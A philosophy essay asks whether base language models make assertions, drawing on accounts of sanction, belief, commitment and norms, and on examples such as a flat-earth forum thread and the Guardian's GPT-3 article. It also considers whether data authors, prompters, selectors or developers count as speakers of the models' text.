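Whether a base model asserts anything depends on what training rewards. Pretraining rewards a network for matching the text people wrote, so its outputs may have no function beyond being probable. Developers can also fine-tune a network for correctness, or for groundedness, which roughly means keeping to reliable sources. The network then produces its sentences partly because similar ones were accurate, which could give them the function of describing the world.

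The requirement of sanction comes from Butlin and Viebahn's view of assertion as a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, it requires that a speaker's audience track her credibility, that she be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for her. Butlin and Viebahn think that people can track a chatbot's credibility and that training on human feedback may make it sensitive to their judgments. But they see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. Its users track its credibility and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 19 degrees.

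A base model is even further from asserting anything. Readers can count how often its text is accurate, but the count combines text written in the voices of beekeepers, jokers and liars. And since nobody reads the network's output during pretraining, it can't learn to protect a reputation.

The requirement that lost credibility be bad for the speaker may seem too strict, since a man who posts from a throwaway account has no reputation to lose there but still asserts things. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he only has to be the kind of being others could sanction, for instance if they found out his name.

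### A flat-earth forum

Suppose a prompt reproduces a thread from a forum for people who believe the Earth is flat, and ends with a new post that begins "The Earth is". Suppose also that on the real forum, 95% of such posts continue with "flat" and 5% with "round". A network that gives the two words those probabilities has an average training penalty of about 0.20. If the probabilities were reversed to favor the true answer, the average penalty would be about 2.85, so training pushes the network toward the false one.

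A base model that writes "flat" here is doing exactly what it was trained to do. If its outputs had the function of describing the world, the false post would be a failure, like a compass pointing south. This seems to me the clearest support for Butlin and Viebahn's verdict.

The 0.95 is an estimate of what people on the forum write, not the network's confidence about the shape of the Earth. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) illustrates this distinction with a biased coin. A model that completes a sentence about the outcome may reproduce biases in how people write about coins, while a user may want to know how often this coin lands heads. Brette argues in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* that if the training data contain conflicting claims about the shape of the Earth, a model's answer will depend on how someone cues it.

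Popular misconceptions have a similar effect even when the text doesn't come from a forum where people would be expected to repeat them. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested several models of the time on 817 questions. The best, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpfulness, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at predicting what people wrongly believe. Later models did better on the test, so the trend with size doesn't always hold.

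### When most of the text is true

Most text doesn't come from flat-earth forums. If the training data are mostly accurate, a network that tracks the truth will predict them better, and perhaps its outputs acquire a descriptive function that way. Joshi and colleagues, who proposed that networks learn to represent a truthful persona, found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about topics outside the set. This result fits the reply because it suggests that the model could already distinguish truthful from untruthful text to some extent.

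But representing facts about the Earth also helps a network continue posts on the flat-earth forum, since it is easier to write a convincing flat-earther if you know which facts he has to explain away. Training rewards the network for using what it represents about the Earth to write true sentences in an encyclopedia and false ones in the forum. Similarly, a court stenographer's record will be full of truths if all the witnesses are honest, and knowing the facts of the case may help her make out a mumbled word. But her job is to record what the witnesses say, including any lies.

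A developer could try to leave out the liars. Brette thinks it naive to expect that selecting academic textbooks would produce a consistent body of truths, because science doesn't progress by simply piling them up. Even a perfect selection wouldn't make a base model reliable, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved. They assume training data without a single error. A model could then avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting a training document at random, but it would be a poor estimate of the distribution of text. To see what a good estimate does, they use the network as a judge. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a certain threshold, and they test it on an even mix of training statements and random errors. Their result is

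err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the network generates an error, and err_judge is how often it misjudges statements. V and E are the sets of valid statements and possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining.

No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

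This limits how far readers should trust a base model, but it doesn't determine what the model's outputs are for. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in five still has the function of detecting smoke. If the training data had no errors, it would be hard to tell whether training had selected outputs for being true or for being typical, because no example would separate the two. But real training data include flat-earth forums, where false claims are typical, and training on them favours what is typical over what is true.

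The outputs may have a descriptive function even if the network was not trained for truth. If Grindrod is right to apply Millikan's theory to language models, the models' sentences inherit the function of informing from earlier statements. But the sentences on a photocopied forum page also come from earlier statements, and the photocopier asserts none of them. If this origin is enough for a descriptive function, then the photocopier must fail to assert because it does not meet the requirement of sanction, and a base model would not meet it either.

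### Who takes it back?

People who assert something have to deal with objections. In the thread about the mountain pass, the prompt ends where ridgeline has to answer marta_k's objection. The model may have him defend his claim or write, "You're right, I was thinking of the lower road. Sorry." If the prompt ends just before his name, the model may instead move on to a new poster who asks whether the café at the top is open.

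If ridgeline withdraws the claim, it is natural to say that he has retracted it. It is harder to say that the network has, because the claim was in the prompt, which a person may have typed. We could have the network generate the whole thread instead, including the claim. But given the same tokens, it would assign the withdrawal the same probability whether it had generated the claim itself or a person had written it.

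People sometimes retract claims they never made. A new press secretary can withdraw what her predecessor told reporters, because both spoke for the government, which is the principal in Goffman's sense. Nothing in the thread corresponds to the government. The network wrote ridgeline's withdrawal, but it also wrote marta_k's objection, and it would have written a defence if the sampling had gone differently.

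A retraction should also change what happens afterwards. It does within the thread, where ridgeline probably won't repeat that the pass is open after apologising for saying so. But the apology doesn't change the network's parameters, so if someone starts a new thread about the same pass, the network is as likely as ever to write that it is open.

A person who ignores a challenge may be avoiding it, and others can press him to answer. When the continuation moves on to the café, ridgeline hasn't exactly dodged the objection, because whoever controls the prompt decides whether he has to account for himself. They can make him answer by typing his name and running the program again.

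Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that even chatbots can offer only rote apologies. The words have the right form, but chatbots lack capacities that an apology requires, so the words can't do some of the important things that apologies do. Ridgeline's "Sorry" has this problem too, and it is also one character's apology to another. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma. Responsibility for what chatbots seem to say appears to belong to the chatbots themselves, so either they don't speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility. Broadening it would help less with a base model, since we would still have to decide whether to hold ridgeline, marta_k or the network responsible.

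### Belief, commitment and knowledge

The tests so far have treated assertion as something that makes a speaker answerable. On commitment accounts, asserting consists in becoming answerable, so a speaker who asserts that the pass is open commits to defending the claim or withdrawing it. The retraction test therefore counts heavily against a base model on these accounts, because nobody outside the thread has made that commitment.

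Other accounts start from belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frege's view that a person first entertains a thought, then judges it by acknowledging that it is true, and that an assertion is the outward sign of this judgment. When a base model writes that the pass is "open", the program also takes a step, from a set of probabilities to one word. But this step only determines the text, and does not amount to acknowledging that the pass is open.

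On a less demanding version, a sentence might express a belief if a belief-like internal state produced it. Some of these states seem to belong to the role the model is playing rather than to the model itself. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 that separated factual answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. When they replayed conversations to the model, answers to basic science questions mostly kept their positions along this direction, but answers about the topic of the conversation could switch sides. In a script where two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, the representations began to oscillate after a few turns.

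The Gemma model had been through post-training, and Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller shifts when they trained a model to answer as historical figures. If base models behave like Gemma, though, the state behind ridgeline's post could reverse when marta_k's text begins, so it would be odd to call that state the network's belief about the road.

Moore's paradox gives a further reason to doubt that the network asserts what both users write. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it. Suppose ridgeline writes "The pass is open" and marta_k answers "I don't believe it is". If the network were asserting both, the thread would contain a Moorean assertion spread over two posts. But it reads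 as an ordinary disagreement, even when we know that one network wrote it all.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models recognise Moore's paradox. The models mostly found Moorean sentences odd, even after rewording. They also distinguished asserting a claim from reading it aloud, accepting the sentences much more readily when a character called Robin was reading the disputed claim from a worksheet and adding her own comment. That context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence.

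Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what it could say given various combinations of evidence and belief and, separately, what states a speaker might be in if she said those things. The answers didn't match, so the models weren't judging Robin by working out when they would say the sentence themselves. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Unlike base models, these models follow instructions, but a base model could avoid having ridgeline write a Moorean sentence just because people rarely write one.

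On a third kind of account, assertion is the speech act governed by a certain norm, such as that one should assert only what one knows. Liars break this norm but still make assertions, because the norm applies to them. The philosopher Peter Pagin compares this to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. A base model is trained to follow a different rule. When it writes "flat" on the forum, it violates the norm of knowledge but does exactly what it was trained to do. This doesn't prove that the norm can't apply to it, since the norm applies to a salesman even though his bonus may reward him for saying false things. But nothing in pretraining makes the norm apply to the model.

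In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) bases his account on how assertion passes on knowledge. In the best cases, he argues, a speaker cares about getting things right for the person she is talking to, which is a form of respect. Respect within a joint activity calls for respect in return. We don't owe language models that kind of respect, so he concludes that they aren't cooperative speakers and can't assert.

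Almotahari considers the reply that models make "quasi-assertions", which inform people in much the same way as assertions but don't require beliefs or intentions. Passengers, for example, learn the same thing from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. He thinks that if quasi-assertion doesn't depend on cooperation, it is a different way of passing on knowledge. Even if one rejects his argument from what we owe to models, which moves rather quickly from a moral claim to a claim about what they can do, the airport comparison is weak for base models. The airport sets up its computer to tell passengers about their flights, while a base model given a driver's question about the pass may continue with three more drivers asking the same thing.

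### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne find chatbots a more difficult case. Chatbots are arguably meant, in part, to inform people. They seem to switch between stating, asking, quoting and pretending, and people worry about a falsehood in a factual answer but not in a short story they requested. Advanced chatbots also often defend or explain their statements, avoid contradicting them, and withdraw them when someone shows that the statements are wrong.

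There are also serious objections to the view that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots may not understand their sentences, or may lack the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires. On Grice's analysis, speakers also seem to need thoughts about other people's thoughts, and Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanction raises doubts about whether norms apply to chatbots. Williams and Bayne therefore see a dilemma, since neither accepting nor rejecting chatbot assertion accounts for all the considerations on both sides. They are also dissatisfied with treating chatbots as proxies for someone else or, as Mallory does, as fictional speakers.

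Williams and Bayne base their own answer on how children learn to talk. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be doing something like asserting that she went there. But she may only partly understand her words, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only partially, and they think chatbots are proto-asserters too. They exclude the self-calibrating thermometer because, among other things, it can't defend its readings or switch to another kind of talk.

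Some of this carries over to base models. The case for partial understanding relies mainly on what networks represent after training on text, so it doesn't require post-training. Williams and Bayne cite, as evidence of somewhat belief-like states, an experiment in which shifting activations along certain directions caused two LLaMA models to treat false statements as true. Base models also switch between kinds of talk even more freely than chatbots do.

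The comparison with a toddler fails because the speaker in a base model's text changes with the document. The same child says "zoo!" and later pretends to be a lion, but a sermon and a quarrel written by the model have different speakers. If a carer tells the toddler that her dinosaur is a rhinoceros, she may get it right next week, whereas marta_k's correction affects only the rest of the thread. It would make more sense to call ridgeline a proto-asserter than to call the network one, but he doesn't exist outside the thread, so he can't improve after it ends.

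### Praying for rain

Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that even chatbots can't perform speech acts, such as assertion. His argument is about causes, and it starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if you changed one of them. In church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The prayers probably didn't bring the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts in that region also tended to end in rain. We can't learn this from the correlation alone, because we could see the same correlation if the prayers worked.

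Tiehen's argument then goes as follows:

1. Language models learn only correlations, so they can't understand causes.
2. Understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, for example that beliefs and desires cause actions.
3. So language models have no understanding of minds.
4. An assertion requires the intentions that Grice described, which are about beliefs and other intentions.
5. Nothing can form an intention about beliefs and intentions without understanding what they are.
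6. So language models can't assert.

Tiehen doesn't need to deny that models have intentions of other kinds, and he grants that their sentences have conventional meanings. A chatbot that answers prayer requests for a church could write "Please God, make it rain" at the right moments. He would still deny that it was praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear the words and act on them.

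Models do well on tests of reasoning about minds. On questions about six layers of mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen argues that a model could get these results by learning how words like "belief" and "desire" relate to each other in text, without representing the states they stand for.

The claim that models can't understand causes is the weakest part of the argument. Pearl's point is about data that record only correlations, but a large body of text also contains reports by people who changed things and saw what happened. A gardener writes that she moved the pots and the leaves recovered, and a medical journal describes who got the drug and who got the placebo. Someone who had never run an experiment could learn a good deal about causes by reading these reports, and Tiehen would have to explain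 why a network can't. He acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial.

The argument fits base models better than chatbots, though, because a network in pretraining never produces a sentence and learns how it affects a reader. Its conclusion may hold for base models even if they understand minds very well, since representing other people's intentions isn't the same as having an intention. Tiehen concedes that his argument may not work if asserting means expressing a belief and a speaker can do this without having the concept of belief. The base model would then need a belief to express, and ridgeline's changing posts make it hard to find one.

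### Uttering words as words

Base models can do something more modest than assert. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts a speaker performs in saying something, and Green uses three of them in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. Someone performs a phatic act by uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. If she also understands what they mean, she performs a locutionary act. She performs an illocutionary act, such as asserting or promising, when she commits herself to something by uttering them. An actor on stage understands his lines but doesn't commit himself to them.

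Green says he can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to the fact that it consists of a noun and a verb. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not contain any words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it got there. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. He takes no position on whether they can do more.

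This argument applies to base models more easily than the others do, because networks learn grammar in pretraining. One could object that even a phatic act needs an agent, and that sensitivity to grammar doesn't make the network one. But Green sets a low bar, and grammar affects a base model's choice of words much more than it affects the dust.

The difference between these acts affects how we can report them. If Green says "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, we can quote him, but we can't report that he said that the dog barks. Similarly, a driver who finds the thread can correctly report that a network produced the words "the pass is open", but he can't report that it told him the pass was open unless it performed more than a phatic act.

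## Can the people who write, prompt, select or build be the speakers?

The remaining candidates are the people who wrote the training data, typed the prompt, picked or published the continuation, or built the network. All of them can intend things and answer for what they say, and no one has shown that the network or ridgeline can. It is less clear that any of them has the connection to the text that a speaker needs.

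### The people who wrote the training data

Real beekeepers meant what they wrote about damp hives, and their words may give the bee page derivative meaning. But none of them composed the page, and nobody asked them to approve it.

Most people who write web pages would agree that tilting a hive lets the water run out, but agreeing on something doesn't amount to saying it together. If everyone in a village thinks the bridge is unsafe and a child paints "unsafe" on it, the village hasn't made a statement. A city council can make one because it has a procedure for deciding what it says. People who write web pages have no such procedure, and they disagree about some things, including whether the Earth is flat.

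Models sometimes reproduce a training passage word for word, which is closer to a recording. If a base model repeats a road office's old notice that a mountain pass is closed, the office did once say that. But it was talking about that week's snow, and it hasn't announced anything to a driver who reads the notice today.

### Speaking through a machine

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) argue that a machine could assert or warn on someone else's behalf. They start from ordinary human practices. A letter or voice message records a speech act that somebody performed. A proxy performs one for somebody else, as when a city council member announces that the council approves the money for a bus station, though she voted against it. Speech acts can also be conditional. Suppose a woman said in October 2020 that if Biden won, he would tackle the pandemic. She did not assert that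 he would tackle it, but his victory committed her to that claim.

A state tax shows how proxies and commitments work together. If a state taxes income at 6% and someone earns $50,000, the state is already committed to demanding $3,000 from him, even if nobody has demanded it yet. A tax collector then makes the demand by letter. On Grice's account, the collector would have to intend the taxpayer to respond partly because he recognises the collector's intention. Green and Michel think the collector, as the state's proxy, doesn't need this intention as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within its commitments.

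Green and Michel then imagine machines doing such work. Traffic I is a system of cameras that sends fines to speeding drivers by letter. They doubt that Traffic I itself asserts anything, because it has no objectives of its own. RobotCop patrols the road, asks drivers about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine. Green and Michel think RobotCop would have beliefs and objectives, and could therefore perform speech acts for the police. They claim only that such a machine is possible.

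Traffic I is the more useful example for the question of who is responsible for the words because, whatever the cameras lack, the driver can complain to the municipality.

### What someone has to settle beforehand

Nobody at the municipality reads the letter before it goes out, so people can apparently be responsible for words they have never seen. But the municipality had already decided what the letter should say in each case, including how much drivers owe for speeding, and the camera supplies the speed.

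A prompt doesn't imply its continuation the way the tax rate and the man's income together imply that he owes $3,000. The words "Last winter was the hardest, because" make damp a likely continuation, but someone who writes them isn't committed to saying that the reason was damp rather than mice.

Suppose a real beekeeper uses a base model to continue such openings and has a program post the results on her website without her reading them. The advice to tilt hives forward may be what she would have said, but another run might advise tilting them backward, and nothing in her setup would prevent that. Similarly, a tax collector who rolled dice to fill in the amounts would not be applying the tax code, even when an amount happened to be right.

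It is hard to say exactly how closely a proxy must follow the principal's commitments. Green and Michel write that a collector who invents a debt has lied on behalf of the state, although the tax code doesn't commit the state to demanding that money. His office must therefore matter, apart from the letter's contents. The beekeeper could give her program a similar office by telling visitors that its posts are her advice. She would then have to answer for the post about tilting backward, much as someone who signs a blank cheque may owe whatever amount another person writes in.

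She still wouldn't have meant it. She may vaguely intend visitors to believe the posts, whatever their content, but she doesn't know what that content will be. The municipality, by contrast, can say what kind of information its letters will contain and why it should be accurate. I think the beekeeper is responsible for the advice even though nobody gave it, so she is less than a speaker in the sense used here.

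Green and Michel's argument also begins with machines, such as Traffic I, whose designers want them to convey the information in their sentences. A base model isn't such a machine, for much the same reason that Butlin and Viebahn deny that its outputs have the function of describing the world. Someone would have to build it into a larger system with that purpose before the argument could apply.

### How much a selector contributes

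Someone who reads the text before publishing it has a better claim. Many people who work with base models generate a batch of continuations and keep the one they like. We can estimate how much of the result is theirs by counting bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 64 continuations supplies at most

log₂ 64 = 6 bits

and less if the choice is partly random. Suppose each continuation is 100 tokens long and each token carries 3 bits on average, as if the program drew it from eight equally likely tokens. The passage then carries about 300 bits, and the selector has supplied 2% of them.

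She can contribute more by choosing more often. If she picks from 8 options after every 10 tokens, she makes ten choices of up to 3 bits each, which supply at most 30 of the passage's 300 bits. To supply all 300 bits by choosing among finished passages, she would need about 2^300 of them.

A paralysed writer who dictates a book by blinking when a helper reaches the right letter also only selects, yet she is plainly its author. Selecting can therefore amount to writing, and the share of bits the selector supplies is a rough guide to how close it comes. The guide is rough because bits don't measure importance. A single bit can decide whether ridgeline's pass is open or closed, while dozens go into his phrasing.

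Whether a person endorses a text doesn't depend on what share of its information they supplied. A tenant who chooses between two standard leases supplies one bit, yet she is bound by every clause of the one she chooses. A speechwriter may supply nearly all the bits in a speech without being answerable for the policy in it.

### Two publications

Janus's essay "Simulators" includes passages by GPT-3, which are marked by a distinct style. Janus gave the model an outline, had it write a draft and put excerpts from it into the essay. Janus's credits for the draft list 1,455 tokens and 196.82 bits of selection, or about 0.14 bits per token. If each token carried 3 bits, the draft would contain 4,365 bits, and selection would account for less than 5% of them.

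Besides selecting text, janus had already made many of the points in the outline. For example, janus wrote there that the network can't be identified with any of its simulacra, and GPT-3 then wrote that none of them "are the algorithm itself". Here the model came close to acting as a proxy, because it put one of janus's commitments into words.

Other passages that GPT-3 generated went beyond the outline. One compares using GPT-3 as an agent to getting an agnostic politician to endorse hardline beliefs, and the outline doesn't mention politicians. Janus could hardly have been committed to the comparison before reading it, but then tidied the wording, changing "oppo party" to "opposing party", and published the comparison as part of the essay's argument. In Goffman's terms, this made janus the comparison's principal, and so answerable for it, although GPT-3 had produced almost all the words.

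The same comparison appears on the page with the credits, where janus reproduced the draft as a specimen of GPT-3's output. The draft's opening paragraph calls large models a "novel trenchant of algorithms", and janus doesn't have to defend that phrase just because the page displays it. Someone who publishes words is their principal only if they present the words as their own claim.

*language ex machina* is a less clear case. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all of this essay, and the person who published it selected the continuations and made small edits. The publisher tells readers that everything in it is there "for a reason", but warns that not all of it is true and that most of the links lead nowhere. When a reader praised the essay, the publisher replied that they had written almost none of the words, but that most of the ideas were their own or too similar to their own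 to be an accident. The publisher seems to mean something by the essay as a whole without asserting each sentence, as a novelist can.

In September 2020, The Guardian published an opinion piece made from the output of GPT-3, then a base model, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) reports that the instructions were to write a short piece on why people have nothing to fear from AI. Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, generated eight articles, and an editor combined the "most thought-provoking" parts, as the journalism trade magazine Press Gazette reported. Porr told Smith, who covered the episode for California Magazine, that the content came from GPT-3 "but not verbatim".

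The headline therefore exaggerated. An essay from NYU ITP, a graduate programme in interactive media, doubted that editing normally involves pasting together eight versions of an opinion piece. The Next Web complained that the newspaper hadn't disclosed its changes, which made it hard to tell whether GPT-3 or the editors were mainly responsible. People also wrote some of the lines in the robot's voice. Smith attributes a line about Stephen Hawking's warning to the "robotic author", but it came from the introduction the newspaper had supplied in the prompt.

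The Guardian's editors may well have shaped their article more than janus shaped GPT-3's draft, but they didn't adopt the article's argument. Its promise that AI won't destroy humans isn't the Guardian's own, just as the newspaper doesn't endorse everything its guest columnists write. A guest columnist would normally be responsible for the column, but the Guardian presented GPT-3 as the columnist. The newspaper is still responsible for claiming that a robot wrote the entire article and for deciding to print it.

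Publishing a page can also change what its sentences mean. Suppose a man who has never kept bees publishes the bee page under his own name. "I" now refers to him, so "I lost both colonies by February" becomes a lie, even though he didn't write it.

He couldn't adopt the forum thread in the same way, because he can't endorse what both ridgeline and marta_k say. If he posted it as a real conversation, he would deceive readers about where it came from, and the driver could justly blame him for passing off an invented report as a real one. But he still wouldn't have asserted himself that the pass was open, since people who host forums don't normally assert what their users write.

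### The developer's intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names a model uses can refer to people because of what its designers intended. The essay starts with a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank sends a message for "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. This is because the father meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank and its customers share the intention that such messages refer to the right people.

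The essay argues that ChatGPT's names have no connection of this sort to the people who wrote its training data, because training uses their posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. But photocopying also doesn't depend on what the sentences on a page are about, and the names on the copy still refer.

The positive part of the argument is that something without intentions can display truths if its makers designed it to. A thermostat that correctly displays 70.3 degrees displays a truth because its makers built it to show the temperature. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers set out to make something that gives true and relevant answers. On this view, an accidental duplicate that nobody had trained on people's writing would not give anyone truths.

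This argument doesn't transfer easily to a base model, whose designers want it to predict what people write, whether or not what they write is true. A display could be built to show the temperature a passer-by would most likely guess. If it shows 60 degrees when the temperature is 52, it may be working perfectly, and its maker hasn't told anyone that the temperature is 60. Similarly, when a base model continues a flat-earth post with "flat", its developer hasn't told anyone that the earth is flat.

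The maker of this display still intends its numbers to stand for degrees. Similarly, the developer of a base model wants it to use words as people do, which could help "Paris" in its text refer to Paris. The developer's intentions might therefore contribute to what the words mean without making the developer the speaker.

Green and Michel credit the philosopher Philip Nickel with the point that the people behind a machine bear the ultimate responsibility for any speech acts it performs. A developer may be responsible for harm that a base model's text causes, but this needn't make the developer a speaker. A ladder company is responsible if a rung breaks, even though it hasn't told anyone anything by making the ladder. If the developer ran the model behind a web page called "Today's road conditions", a driver who read there that a mountain pass was open could fairly complain that the developer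 had told him so. He could make the same complaint about anyone else who put up that page, whether or not they had built the model.
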